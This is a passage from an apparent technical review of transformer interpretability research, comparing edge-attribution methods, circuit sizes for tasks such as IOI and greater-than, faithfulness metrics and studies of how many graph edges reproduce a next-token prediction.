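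The choice of method may matter more for some tasks than others. On IOI, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that most methods broadly agree on how to rank the heads of the published circuit. One exception is head 9.6 (counting from zero). Some methods that learn which nodes to keep rank it highly, while integrated gradients and even direct interventions rank it near the bottom.

### Heavy tails as a description

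No one seems to have published a power-law or lognormal fit, or a concentration curve, for the edge scores of a transformer, so "heavy-tailed" describes how the histograms look and is not a tested result. Syed and colleagues report almost enough to calculate one measure of concentration, the participation ratio, which depends only on the number of edges, the mean absolute score and the mean squared score. Their means and standard deviations give the mean squared score but not the mean absolute score.

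The closest evidence is about nodes rather than edges. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) plots attribution scores for the components involved in choosing between short-term and long-term outcomes. Neither a power law nor an exponential fits the scores. Most are near zero, but even the highest-scoring components each account for at most a fraction of a percent of the total, so concentration can be very low even when most scores are near zero. The distribution has no natural gap that would separate a circuit from the remaining components, and the paper describes the circuit as highly diffuse. *AtP* plots the true patching effects of nodes in four Pythia models but fits no distribution to them.

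For comparison, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates how much each training text affects a model's output. For most queries, the 500 highest scores out of more than 5 million follow a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, and a goodness-of-fit test does not reject a power law. Nobody seems to have done even this much analysis of edge scores.

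Edge scores would also be harder to test, because the standard procedure assumes independent values, and a node whose output changes a lot between prompts tends to give large scores to many of its outgoing edges. Each EAP score is also the product of the size of a difference, the size of a gradient and the cosine of the angle between them. As with path strengths, the scores could look heavy-tailed even if neither the differences nor the gradients were.

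### Which components the top edges touch

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) analysed 75 circuits in five Pythia models and found that 54–62% of the circuits' edges were attention edges and 29–38% were MLP edges. But heads greatly outnumber MLPs. In GPT-2 small, 99.7% of all edges connect to at least one head, and only 10.5% connect to at least one MLP. If the Pythia graphs are similar, MLP edges are several times more common in the circuits than they would be by chance. Edges into the final output make up 7–13% of the circuits' edges, compared with 0.5% of all edges in GPT-2 small.

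Li and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each node type's share of the top 400 edges by its share of the model's nodes. MLPs and especially the output were over-represented. Since they ranked edges, dividing by each type's share of the model's edges would be a better correction. MLPs are 7.6% of GPT-2 small's nodes, but 3.1% of its edges end in an MLP and 10.5% start or end in one, so the size of the excess depends on which edges one counts.

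*Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (Zhang, Hu and Wang, 2025) lists the nodes in 100-edge circuits for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on IOI, so readers can compare scoring methods.

| Scoring method | Heads included (of 144) | MLPs included (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 7 (5%) | 5 (42%) |
| EAP-IG | 16 (11%) | 11 (92%) |
| EAP-IG with KL divergence | 19 (13%) | 4 (33%) |

MLPs are over-represented more than eightfold under the first two methods but less than threefold under the third, even though the average head has more edges than the average MLP (423 against 289). EAP's nodes lie mostly in the final layers, while those of the other two methods are spread more evenly.

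Li and colleagues summed the scores of the top 400 edges in each layer and measured the entropy of these sums across layers, scaled so that 1 means an even spread. The values ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. In a 12-layer model, this is equivalent to an even spread over roughly three to six layers. Leaving out the other edges probably makes the scores look more concentrated in a few layers than they are.

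Some of the MLPs' prominence may have little to do with the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks and found that most of the shared components are MLPs, while heads appear mainly in the parts that differ.

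## How many edges are enough to reproduce a behaviour

Edge scores estimate what each edge does on its own, so even exact scores would not show how many edges a behaviour needs. To find out, researchers keep a small set of edges, ablate all the others and check whether the behaviour remains. The circuit's size is the number of edges in the smallest set that preserves the behaviour. Papers often report this size as a fraction of the model's edges, to support the claim that a small part of the model produces most of the behaviour.

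### Reading the size off a curve

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Rank the edges by importance, or learn which ones to keep.
2. Keep k edges and run the model on clean prompts, with every other edge carrying its value from the corrupted run.
3. Compute the faithfulness F(k), which is 0 for the fully corrupted model and 1 for the intact one.
4. Repeat for many values of k, and take the first k at which F(k) reaches a chosen target.

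A common target is to reproduce 85% of the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues adopted it in 2024, hoping to reach it with 1–2% of the edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same target for GPT-2 small and three newer models.

The result is only an upper limit on the smallest possible circuit. There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, so nobody can check them all. Most studies also test only a few sizes. If a 2,000-edge circuit fails and a 4,000-edge circuit passes, the size at which circuits start to pass could be anywhere in between.

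### Choosing the edges

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery; Conmy et al.) removes edges greedily, starting with the whole graph and working backwards from the output. At each node, it corrupts the incoming edges one at a time and measures how much each corruption increases the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC leaves the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise it restores the edge. The user chooses τ rather than the number of edges k, so drawing a curve takes many runs. The order in which ACDC visits the edges can also change the result.

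Top-k selection ranks edges by the absolute value of a score, such as the EAP score, and keeps the first k. It is fast because one ranking gives circuits of every size. However, the top edges may not connect to each other, and an edge leaving a head with no clean inputs carries only corrupted information. Hanna and colleagues therefore built circuits starting from the output, adding high-scoring edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit. They then deleted any node left without inputs or outputs. On subject-verb agreement, this step removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

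Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learns which edges to keep. It freezes the model's weights and gives each edge a mask z between 0 and 1, so that the edge carries

z · (current value) + (1 − z) · (corrupted value).

Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty pushes them towards 0. At the end, each mask becomes exactly 0 or 1. Because the masks are trained together, the value of one edge can depend on which others remain, unlike in a fixed ranking.

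Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on IOI with 200 prompts and circuits of about 1,100 edges. EAP took 21 seconds, and its circuit had a KL divergence of 3.47 from the full model. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and reached 0.25, and ACDC took more than five hours and reached 0.92. Guessing between the two names would give about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better.

### IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small

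The 2023 and 2024 figures below are dated, but newer papers still use them for comparison. Conmy and colleagues produced the 2023 figures by converting the original hand-found circuits into lists of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues produced the 2024 figures. The 2025 figures are from Gu, Nair and colleagues' *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, which used EAP to discard the least promising edges and Edge Pruning to choose among the rest. The 2026 figures are from Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, which tests GPT-2 small after another billion tokens of ordinary training.

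| Task | Method | Year | Edges | Edge fraction | Match with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | By hand | 2023 | 1,041 | 3.2% | 79% of logit difference; KL 0.44 |
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 2024 | about 1,100 | 3.4% | KL 0.25 |
| IOI | EAP, then Edge Pruning | 2025 | about 1,950 | 6% | KL 0.19 |
| IOI | Top k by EAP-IG | 2026 | 1,000 | 3.1% | Faithfulness 0.87 |
| Greater-than | By hand | 2023 | 262 | 0.8% | 86% of probability difference; KL 0.08 |
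| Greater-than | Edge Pruning | 2024 | about 75 | 0.2% | KL 0.40 |
| Greater-than | Top k by EAP-IG | 2026 | 128 | 0.4% | Faithfulness 0.88 |

Reproducing IOI seems to take several times as many edges as reproducing greater-than. The rows are only roughly comparable, because prompts and corruptions differ between studies.

The smallest circuits tend to lose a lot of the behaviour. The 75-edge greater-than circuit had a probability difference of 0.44, about half of what GPT-2 small achieves on the task. ACDC found a 68-edge circuit for the same task, and Conmy and colleagues stress that all 68 edges belong to the hand-found circuit. This shows that the edges are relevant, but not that they are sufficient. Bhaskar and colleagues also report an IOI circuit of about 390 edges that matches an ACDC circuit of about 1,040, but this is a weak test because ACDC did so badly at a similar size in the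 timing comparison.

Combining EAP with Edge Pruning nearly halved the running time, from 2,921 to 1,579 seconds, at about the same KL divergence as Edge Pruning alone. It didn't make the circuit smaller, because Gu and colleagues fixed the size in advance.

### A circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 3,872,820 edges. The model's task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit for prompts that begin with an instruction and another for prompts that begin with three worked examples. Each search took 32 GPUs about 35 hours.

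| Prompt | Edges in circuit | Edge fraction | Circuit's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 0.027% | 79.25% | 82% | 90% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 0.038% | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

The accuracies are close, but the circuits disagree with the model on about one prompt in ten, even though there are only two possible answers. The instruction circuit has the same number of edges as the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so a person would have just as many edges to interpret. Its edge fraction is about 120 times lower only because CodeLlama-13B has about 120 times as many edges. Bhaskar and colleagues managed to interpret only a small region of the circuit for worked examples.

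### The target decides the size

Elimadi mainly asked whether adversarial training makes circuits smaller. During adversarial training, an attack shifts the token embeddings slightly in whatever direction most increases the model's error, and the model learns to predict well despite the shift. Elimadi trained a standard and a robust copy of GPT-2 small on the same text. Both still scored the correct name above the wrong one on more than 99% of IOI prompts. The table shows the first tested size at which each copy's circuit reached the target on IOI.

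| Target | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 (1.6%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 80% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 85% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 90% | 4,000 (12%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 95% | 16,000 (49%) | 2,000 (6.2%) |

Reproducing IOI in the standard model takes 3% of the edges for a target of 85% and about half of them for 95%. Which model looks more concentrated also depends on the target. The standard model has the smaller circuit at 70%, the two tie at 80% and 85%, and the robust model's circuit is much smaller above 85%. The reason is that the standard model's curve has a long plateau, where it rises only from 0.87 with 1,000 edges to 0.91 with 8,000.

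The advantage at high targets held for all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks, and for a pair trained on a different body of text. The size of the advantage is less certain. The tested edge counts roughly double each time, so the eightfold gap at 95% could be anywhere between fourfold and sixteenfold. The robust model's curve also dips from 0.97 with 2,000 edges to 0.92 with 4,000, then rises to 0.98 with 8,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% at every larger size too, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the gap would be only twofold.

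Reproducing greater-than also takes many more edges when the target is high. The standard model reaches 88% with 128 edges but needs 8,000, a quarter of the graph, to reach 95%.

Other measures of the same two models also give conflicting results. The area under the whole IOI curve, with k on a logarithmic scale, is 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one, which favours the standard model. Elimadi also split each model's activations into learned features and scored how much each feature contributed to IOI. Reaching 90% of the total absolute score took 343 of the standard model's 1,612 active features (21%) and 276 of the robust model's 1,196 (23%). The robust model therefore has fewer features to inspect, but they are not a smaller fraction of its active features.

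Plotting the full curve, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) does for both tasks, avoids having to commit to one target.

### What replaces the missing edges

The value that replaces an ablated edge determines which information the circuit has to supply. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges matters only because it carries token positions, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit can therefore leave the edge out if its value is replaced with one from another prompt, but must include it if the replacement is zero, because that removes the position information.

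The choice of replacement values for removed edges can change the circuit's size considerably in trained models too. On the docstring task, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC twice with the same threshold. It kept 98 edges with corrupted values and 177 with zeros, and the larger circuit's output was also much further from the model's (a KL divergence of 3.35 against 0.67). On a task where a two-layer model continues repeated sequences, though, the circuits found with zeros generally had a lower KL divergence.

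The corrupted prompt also sets the zero point of the faithfulness scale. With Hanna and colleagues' third-name corruption for IOI, the corrupted score b′ is about 0. Elimadi's corruption swaps the two names, which should roughly reverse the logit difference and make b′ about −b. On that scale

F = (m + b) / 2b,

so a circuit with no preference at all scores 0.5, and one that recovers 70% of the logit difference already scores 0.85. This may explain part of a disagreement between the two studies. Hanna and colleagues found that the IOI circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while Elimadi's EAP-IG circuit reached 0.87 with 1,000 edges. A score of 0.6 on Hanna and colleagues' scale would be 0.8 on Elimadi's.

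Some studies, such as *Where Animacy Lives*, work in the opposite direction, running the model on the corrupted prompt and inserting clean values on the circuit's edges. Miller and colleagues point out that clean information can then leak out of the circuit, because a restored edge changes the output of the node it enters, and that output travels along edges outside the circuit. A circuit can therefore reproduce the behaviour with fewer edges than it would need if everything outside it stayed corrupted.

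### Logit difference or KL divergence

The logit difference compares two tokens, while the KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution. A circuit can do very well on logit difference and badly on KL divergence, for example by leaving out the heads that suppress the correct name. When Conmy and colleagues optimised for logit difference, they saw values above 15, compared with the model's own value of about 4 in their tests. ACDC never found the suppressing heads when it used the logit difference. It found them with the KL divergence, but only at a low threshold that kept 443 edges, including some from heads outside the hand-found circuit.

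A minimum target for recovered behaviour favours circuits that overshoot the model. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues therefore measures both how much of the behaviour a circuit recovers and how close it stays to the model. For the first measure, the method ranks edges by signed score, which leaves out edges that suppress the behaviour. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports a baseline score of 2.49 on IOI in GPT-2 small, where circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1. Circuits like these would pass an 85% test with few edges, but they behave quite differently from the model.

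A circuit with a low KL divergence can also be large. On the docstring task, ACDC's 34-edge circuit had a KL divergence of 1.2 and preferred wrong answers on average. Lowering the threshold gave a circuit with a divergence of 0.33, but it had 258 edges, or 19% of the graph.

### Averaging over prompts

Suppose a model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and a circuit has 2.4 and 0.8. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.6 / 2.25 = 71%, so the circuit fails an 85% target. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 60% and 160%, which average to 110%, so the circuit passes.

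Miller and colleagues found the same pattern with the hand-found IOI circuit. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave substantially higher scores than the original method. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model itself has almost no preference on them. *Where Animacy Lives* averages the percentages for individual pairs, so its 85% isn't directly comparable to an 85% calculated from average logit differences.

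An average can also hide large differences between prompts. The IOI circuit consistently scored higher on prompts where the subject comes first than on those where the indirect object does. Scores also varied widely among prompts of the same type, so the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds similar sensitivity to the prompts in EAP circuits that keep 5% of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found using prompts with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three.

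### Random subgraphs

The natural baseline for a circuit is a random subgraph of the same size, but circuit papers rarely seem to report one. A rough calculation suggests that it would do badly. A random set of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small has a 3.1% chance of containing any particular edge, and about a one-in-a-million chance of containing a particular chain of four edges, such as a path from the input through three heads to the output. Random circuits should therefore break the chains that IOI depends on and have a faithfulness near 0. That estimate is uncertain because partial circuits can score well below 0. In Elimadi's standard model, the 32 highest-scoring edges had a faithfulness of −1.08.

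Overlap between circuits is easier to distinguish from chance. The two CodeLlama-13B circuits share 653 edges, while two random sets of the same sizes would share fewer than one on average. With only the shared edges, the model reached 72.5% accuracy on the instruction prompts.

In another baseline, Conmy and colleagues randomised the model instead of the circuit. They shuffled weights among the heads in each layer, which destroyed the model's ability to do the task, and then searched the shuffled model for circuits that reproduced the original model's predictions. All methods did much worse than on the trained model. But an older method that learns a mask over nodes still made some progress, especially with zero ablation, which suggests that learned masks can find circuits that don't exist. Edge Pruning also learns masks, but Bhaskar and colleagues guard against overfitting by testing on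 prompts that the search never used.

### Why the top edges can fail together

Scoring each edge with all the others intact misses edges that can replace each other. In the earlier unit that caps x + y at 1, both edges score zero when both inputs are 1, so top-k selection drops both and the output is wrong. ACDC handles this case better because it removes the first edge and then keeps the second, since removing both would change the output. Its circuit works but contains only one of the two inputs.

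The opposite problem arises when edges work only in combination. The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in IOI do nothing useful without the heads that copy the remaining name. Gu and colleagues found that EAP gave these steering heads low scores and dropped some from small circuits. Using EAP only for a lenient first cut and Edge Pruning for the final selection kept all four steering heads.

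Ranking by absolute score also selects edges that work against the behaviour. Elimadi suspects this is why the smallest IOI circuits scored below zero. Nikankin and colleagues reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges with positive scores. In validation tests on IOI, this brought the circuits closer to the full model for GPT-2 small and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, but moved them slightly further away for Google's Gemma-2. The sign of a score is not always reliable. When Nikankin's team recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the prompts, 9.1% of edges with a non-negligible average score were positive in some resamples and negative in others.

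Nikankin and colleagues replaced the greedy search with an exact optimiser that uses the same scores to find the connected circuit with the highest total. The totals rose significantly, but faithfulness barely improved. Exact scores would not necessarily make circuits more faithful either. On a task where GPT-2 small names the category of an object, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits built from true patching effects were less faithful than those built using EAP-IG with KL divergence.

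Edges can also matter more inside a circuit than in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues removed single edges from both and found that every edge important to the model was also important to the circuit. Removing some other edges made no difference to the model but damaged the circuit, possibly because the circuit lacks the components that normally make up for their loss.

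## How much of the graph reproduces a full next-token prediction

A task circuit only has to get one or two answers right, such as preferring "Mary" to "John". But a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a subgraph that gets the top answer right can still get the others badly wrong. In 2026, one research team made two measurements of how much of the graph is needed to reproduce the whole distribution. In January, Kervadec and colleagues concluded that language models generally compute densely. In May, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) reported pervasive sparsity, even though several of the models were the same. Most of the difference seems to come from how the team ranked the edges.

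### A graph with five million edges

Both studies adapt a graph that Ferrando and Voita used in 2024. Each token position has one node for its embedding and two nodes in each layer, one for the residual stream after the attention step and one for the stream after the MLP step. Each node is the sum of the vectors on its incoming edges. An attention edge carries what one head moves from one position to another or to the same position, an MLP edge carries the MLP's output, and a residual edge carries the residual stream forward unchanged.

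In the graph of GPT-2 small with 32,491 edges, a head can feed any later head directly. Here, its output must travel up the residual edges, mixed with everything else at that position, so cutting one residual edge removes everything earlier layers wrote there. Every route from an input token to the prediction also has the same number of edges, two per layer.

For a 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, Kervadec and colleagues count 5,022,103 edges. The first position can read only from itself, the second from the first two, and so on, giving 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pairs of positions for each head. The last layer has far fewer edges because the model predicts the next token from the final position alone, so what that layer writes at other positions can't affect the prediction.

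| Edges | Each of the first 31 layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5,050 × 32 = 161,600 | 100 × 32 = 3,200 |
| Residual | 2 × 100 = 200 | 2 |
| MLP | 100 | 1 |
| Total | 161,900 | 3,203 |

The graph has 31 × 161,900 + 3,203 = 5,022,103 edges. Attention edges make up 99.8% of them, so a subgraph could keep every residual and MLP edge and still have only 0.19% of the total. Small edge fractions are easier to reach in a graph like this than in one that merges token positions.

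### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita wanted a way to trace any prediction, including those for which nobody has written a corrupted prompt. Their algorithm starts at the final node and scores the edges that enter it. It keeps the edges above a threshold τ, moves to the nodes where those edges start, and repeats until it reaches the input. The score of a vector z entering a node y is

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0),

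divided by the total proximity of all the vectors entering y. Here ‖y‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.

For example, suppose a node receives (3, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (4, 0). The first vector's proximity is 4 − 2 = 2 and the second's is 4 − 4 = 0, so the first gets the whole score. If the scores depended only on size, the first would get two thirds and the second one third, since their L1 norms are 4 and 2.

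The method treats attention weights as constants and needs only one run of the model. On 50 IOI prompts it took 5 seconds, while ACDC took 8 minutes. Kervadec and colleagues kept the backward search but used size instead of proximity, because they found that proximity was a poor guide to which edges reproduce the output distribution. They call the resulting subgraph a trace.

### Comparing two distributions

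To test a trace, Kervadec and colleagues set every other edge to zero, run the model again and compare its output with the original. Their measure of error is the total variation distance,

δ = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − P̂(v)|,

where P(v) is the full model's probability for token v and P̂(v) is the trace's. If the model gives three tokens 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the trace gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. This is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

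KL divergence has no upper limit and is very sensitive to unlikely tokens. Suppose the model gives a token a 1% chance and the trace gives it one in a billion, with the rest of the distribution nearly unchanged. The total variation distance is 0.01, but the KL divergence is about 0.15, and it keeps growing as the trace's probability for that token shrinks.

The team also uses a more intuitive measure, the largest top k% of the probability mass that the trace reproduces. The top k% is the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least k%. If the most likely token has a probability of 25%, it makes up the top 20% on its own.

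### January: a dense result

In January, Kervadec and colleagues scored each edge by the L1 norm of the vector it carries and used the same threshold throughout the graph. They tested 15 thresholds on 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,000 Wikipedia fragments of about 20 words each.

In all 13 models, the error fell roughly linearly as the trace grew. At one threshold, the traces of OLMo2-7B contained 30% of its edges on average and reproduced at most the top 20% of the probability mass, which often covers only the most likely token.

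The team summarised each prompt by its computation density, the area under the curve of error against trace size. An error that fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 would give a density of 0.5, and the measured densities clustered around the middle of the range. A fragment ending "dates back to the 17th century. Then" had a density of 0.8 in OLMo2-7B, so reproducing the model's prediction took almost the whole graph. The team argued that such results call into question the search for small circuits.

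### May: a small core and a long tail

In May, Kervadec and colleagues divided each edge's L1 norm by the total for all edges entering the same node. They also replaced the threshold with a fixed number of edges. A best-first search starts from the output and keeps adding the highest-scoring edge available until it reaches that number. They tested 26 limits on ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 Wikipedia fragments of about 40 words each.

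The table gives the reported fractions as edge counts for a 50-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads, where the full graph has 1,271,053 edges.

| Share of edges | Number of edges | What the trace reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01% | Under 127 | Very little |
| 0.1% | About 1,270 | The likeliest token |
| 1% | About 12,700 | The top 40–60% of the probability mass |

Getting above 60% takes roughly ten times as many edges again. Once a trace reproduces the top 10%, each further ten points multiplies its size by about the same factor. If the top 10% took 0.1% of the edges and the top 50% took 1%, that factor would be about 1.8, and the top 90% would take about 10% of the edges, which is more than 100,000 for the 50-token prompt.

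The poor results at the smallest sizes are partly unavoidable. In a 32-layer model, a route to an input token needs 64 edges, or 0.005% of the 50-token graph. Traces at the three smallest sizes would not reach even one input token, which fits the finding that traces below 0.01% consist almost entirely of edges in the final layers.

Kervadec and colleagues call the trace with about 0.1% of the graph's edges the minimal core. Around 80% of its edges lie in the early and early-middle layers. About half are attention edges, 30% residual edges and 20% MLP edges. In the 50-token graph, the core would contain about one in six of the MLP edges but only one in 2,000 of the attention edges. Larger traces add mostly late-layer and attention edges. The researchers suggest treating 0.1% as the smallest scale at which a circuit can be basically faithful, but that figure applies only to graphs that divide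 the model in the same way.

### What changed between January and May

Both studies include OLMo2-7B and report the share of edges needed to recover the likeliest token. That share was up to 30% in the January study and about 0.1% in the May study, up to a 300-fold difference.

Longer prompts account for little of this. Doubling a prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of attention edges, so a trace with the same number of edges would be about a quarter as large a fraction of the total.

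The change of search accounts for even less. Best-first search takes every edge it can reach with a score above τ before it takes any edge with a score below τ, so when it runs out of edges above τ, it has built exactly the subgraph that the threshold search returns for τ. With the same scores, the two searches therefore pass through the same subgraphs, and a budget's only advantage is that one can choose the sizes to test. Kervadec and colleagues used this to test 17 sizes of 1% or less.

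Scoring updates by raw size favors late ones. Suppose an early node receives a residual vector of size 10 and an update of size 2 from a head, while a late node receives a residual vector of size 200 and an update of size 4. The late update scores higher, although it makes up only 2% of its node's input, against 17% for the early one. A global threshold on raw size would therefore keep late updates that barely change the stream and set to zero early updates that later nodes depend on.

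Real models have this pattern. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The stream grew rapidly with depth and the updates grew more slowly, so around the middle of the model the updates became much smaller relative to the stream. They grew again only in the last few layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes this to the way updates accumulate in the residual stream. Later layers would need ever larger updates to have the same effect, but weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages such updates.

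Scoring is very likely the main cause of the reversal, but this is an inference, because the team did not report a run that changed only the scoring. The alternative scores it tested in May all compare an edge with the node it enters, and none is the raw score from January.

The choice of axis affects how the results look. The steep drop in error between 0.01% and 1% takes up two fifths of the width of a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, but only 1% of a linear axis, where it would be easy to miss. The axis doesn't change the measured errors, though. If the January traces had been as good as the May ones, the error would have dropped almost vertically at the left edge of the plot and then levelled off, instead of falling in a straight line.

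A poor ranking makes any model look dense, because the trace has to grow until it includes the edges that matter. The 30% and 0.1% figures are upper limits on the size of the smallest faithful subgraph, and the lower limit is unknown. The January result is therefore weak evidence that models compute densely. The May result is good evidence that the most likely token needs few edges, but weaker evidence that the rest of the distribution needs many, since a better ranking might reduce that number too.

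### Which predictions need more edges

The two studies agree much more on which inputs need large traces than on how large the traces are. An input that needs a large trace in one model tends to need one in others. The rank correlation of trace size between pairs of models averaged 0.48 in the January study and 0.52 in the May study, where it ranged from 0.26 to 0.71.

Density also rises with the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. The correlations were positive in every model but small, between 0.06 and 0.28 in January and between 0.04 and 0.37 in May. At the May average of 0.22, entropy accounts for only about 5% of the variation in density rankings. Some of this correlation could come from how error is measured. If a model gives one token a probability of 95%, a trace that matches that probability has an error of at most 0.05, whereas a trace of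 a spread-out distribution must match many probabilities to get an error that low.

Predictions of frequent words tend to need fewer edges. In May, the correlation between density and the frequency of the likeliest token was between −0.45 and −0.22. Kervadec and colleagues take this to mean that small traces encode little more than superficial statistics, such as how common each word is. If so, a trace with 0.1% of the edges may get some predictions right because the answer is a common word, without using much of the context.

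The January team also studied text that the models wrote themselves. It gave five models 660 short prompts, had each write 30 more tokens, and fitted a regression that predicted density from each word's frequency and position. Rarer words again had higher density. Density fell as the text grew longer in three models and changed little in the other two. In all five, the first words after the prompt had higher density than average. The team suggests that text written by people is less familiar to a model than its own output and takes more computation to process.

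These correlations may mostly describe the large traces. The May paper defines density as the area under the curve on a logarithmic axis, but its formula weights each interval by its width on a linear axis. Under that formula, everything below 1% of the graph adds at most 0.01 to the density, so the size of the core barely affects it.

The core varies surprisingly little between prompts. Kervadec and colleagues ignored token positions and listed which heads, MLPs and residual connections each trace used. In Qwen3-14B, the most frequently used 20% of components accounted for 80% of the core's edges. For two random prompts, about half of the components used by either were used by both (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5), so two cores of equal size would share about two thirds of their components. Much of the core seems to consist of components that the model uses for almost any text, so listing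 them does little to explain why a particular prompt leads to a particular word.

Ferrando and Voita found both general and specialised components in Llama 2-7B. Heads that copy information from the previous token were among the most important in their layers on general web text, but some of the heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on web text. Contributions were extremely concentrated at the first full stop in a text. Nearly every attention head and MLP outside the first and last few layers had a share close to zero, and the residual stream passed through the layers between almost unchanged. For later tokens, this position worked much like the marker that opens a text, even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation such as "St."

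### Replacing edges with zero

Both studies set every edge outside the trace to zero, which can put the model in states it never reaches in normal use. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, zeroing 71–95% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 0.5% in Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters. Replacing edges with their average values kept accuracy at 14–68% across the five models. The traces reproduce predictions much better than this with more than 99% of edges removed, presumably because most of the removed edges are tiny attention updates, while the residual edges in the trace carry the whole stream.

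Using zeros also forces a trace to include edges that carry the same information on every prompt, like the edge for token positions in Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer. This probably makes the traces larger than necessary, and it may partly explain why the core is so similar from one prompt to the next. The team did not try average values because they are hard to define for such a fine-grained graph.

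Zeroing attention edges also weakens a head's output, because its attention weights normally sum to 1 and the remaining ones sum to less. In May, the team tried removing edges before the model scales the weights, so that the remaining weights still summed to 1, and got consistent results.

The reverse test, which zeroes only the trace's attention and MLP edges, had little effect on the output for traces below 0.01% but caused very high error for slightly larger ones. So the core edges are enough to produce the full model's top answer, and they also matter to the full model. Both studies left the residual edges intact in this test because removing them would obviously ruin the prediction.

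### Size as a stand-in for effect

Computing a vector's size takes little compute, but the size doesn't measure the vector's effect on the prediction. Patching would measure that effect directly, but it would take about five million runs for a single 100-token prompt. Even with scores from a single run, testing the 26 sizes on all 5,000 prompts takes about 66 days on one GPU for a 13-billion-parameter model.

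A large vector can be nearly irrelevant. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes "massive activations", a few entries in the residual stream that can exceed the typical scale by several orders of magnitude. After normalisation, the affected tokens become nearly constant vectors that carry little information about the text. If one entry in a 4,096-entry vector had a size of 1,000 and the others had a size of 1, the large entry would make up about 20% of the L1 norm but almost all of the L2 norm, which squares each entry before adding. The L1 norm is therefore safer, though massive activations still affect it.

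When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B, they found that late layers were about as important as early ones for predicting the current token, although the late layers' updates were much smaller relative to the residual stream. A score based on relative size would rank those late updates too low. The scoring may therefore partly explain why the core is in the early layers, though the trace does recover the most likely token.

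Choosing edges by size still worked better than the alternatives the team tried. In May, the L1 norm gave errors similar to or lower than the L2 norm's at the same trace sizes, and both norms did better than proximity and cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The traces also did better than random subgraphs at every trace size. The random subgraphs were fairly strong baselines, since the January ones always kept the residual edges and the May ones added residual and MLP edges first.

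Mueller and colleagues compared the proximity score from Information Flow Routes with causal methods on narrower tasks. They measured the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is a perfect score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the gap was 0.42 for proximity, 0.75 for random circuits and 0.03 for edge attribution patching. In Llama-3.1 8B, proximity did worse than random on the same task (0.83 against 0.74), while edge attribution patching reached 0.01. Proximity beat random circuits in 8 of 11 combinations of task and model, but usually did much worse than the causal methods. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for L1 scores, or to have tested how small a trace of the full distribution could be if its edges were chosen by causal scores.

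## Shares of influence in pruned attribution graphs

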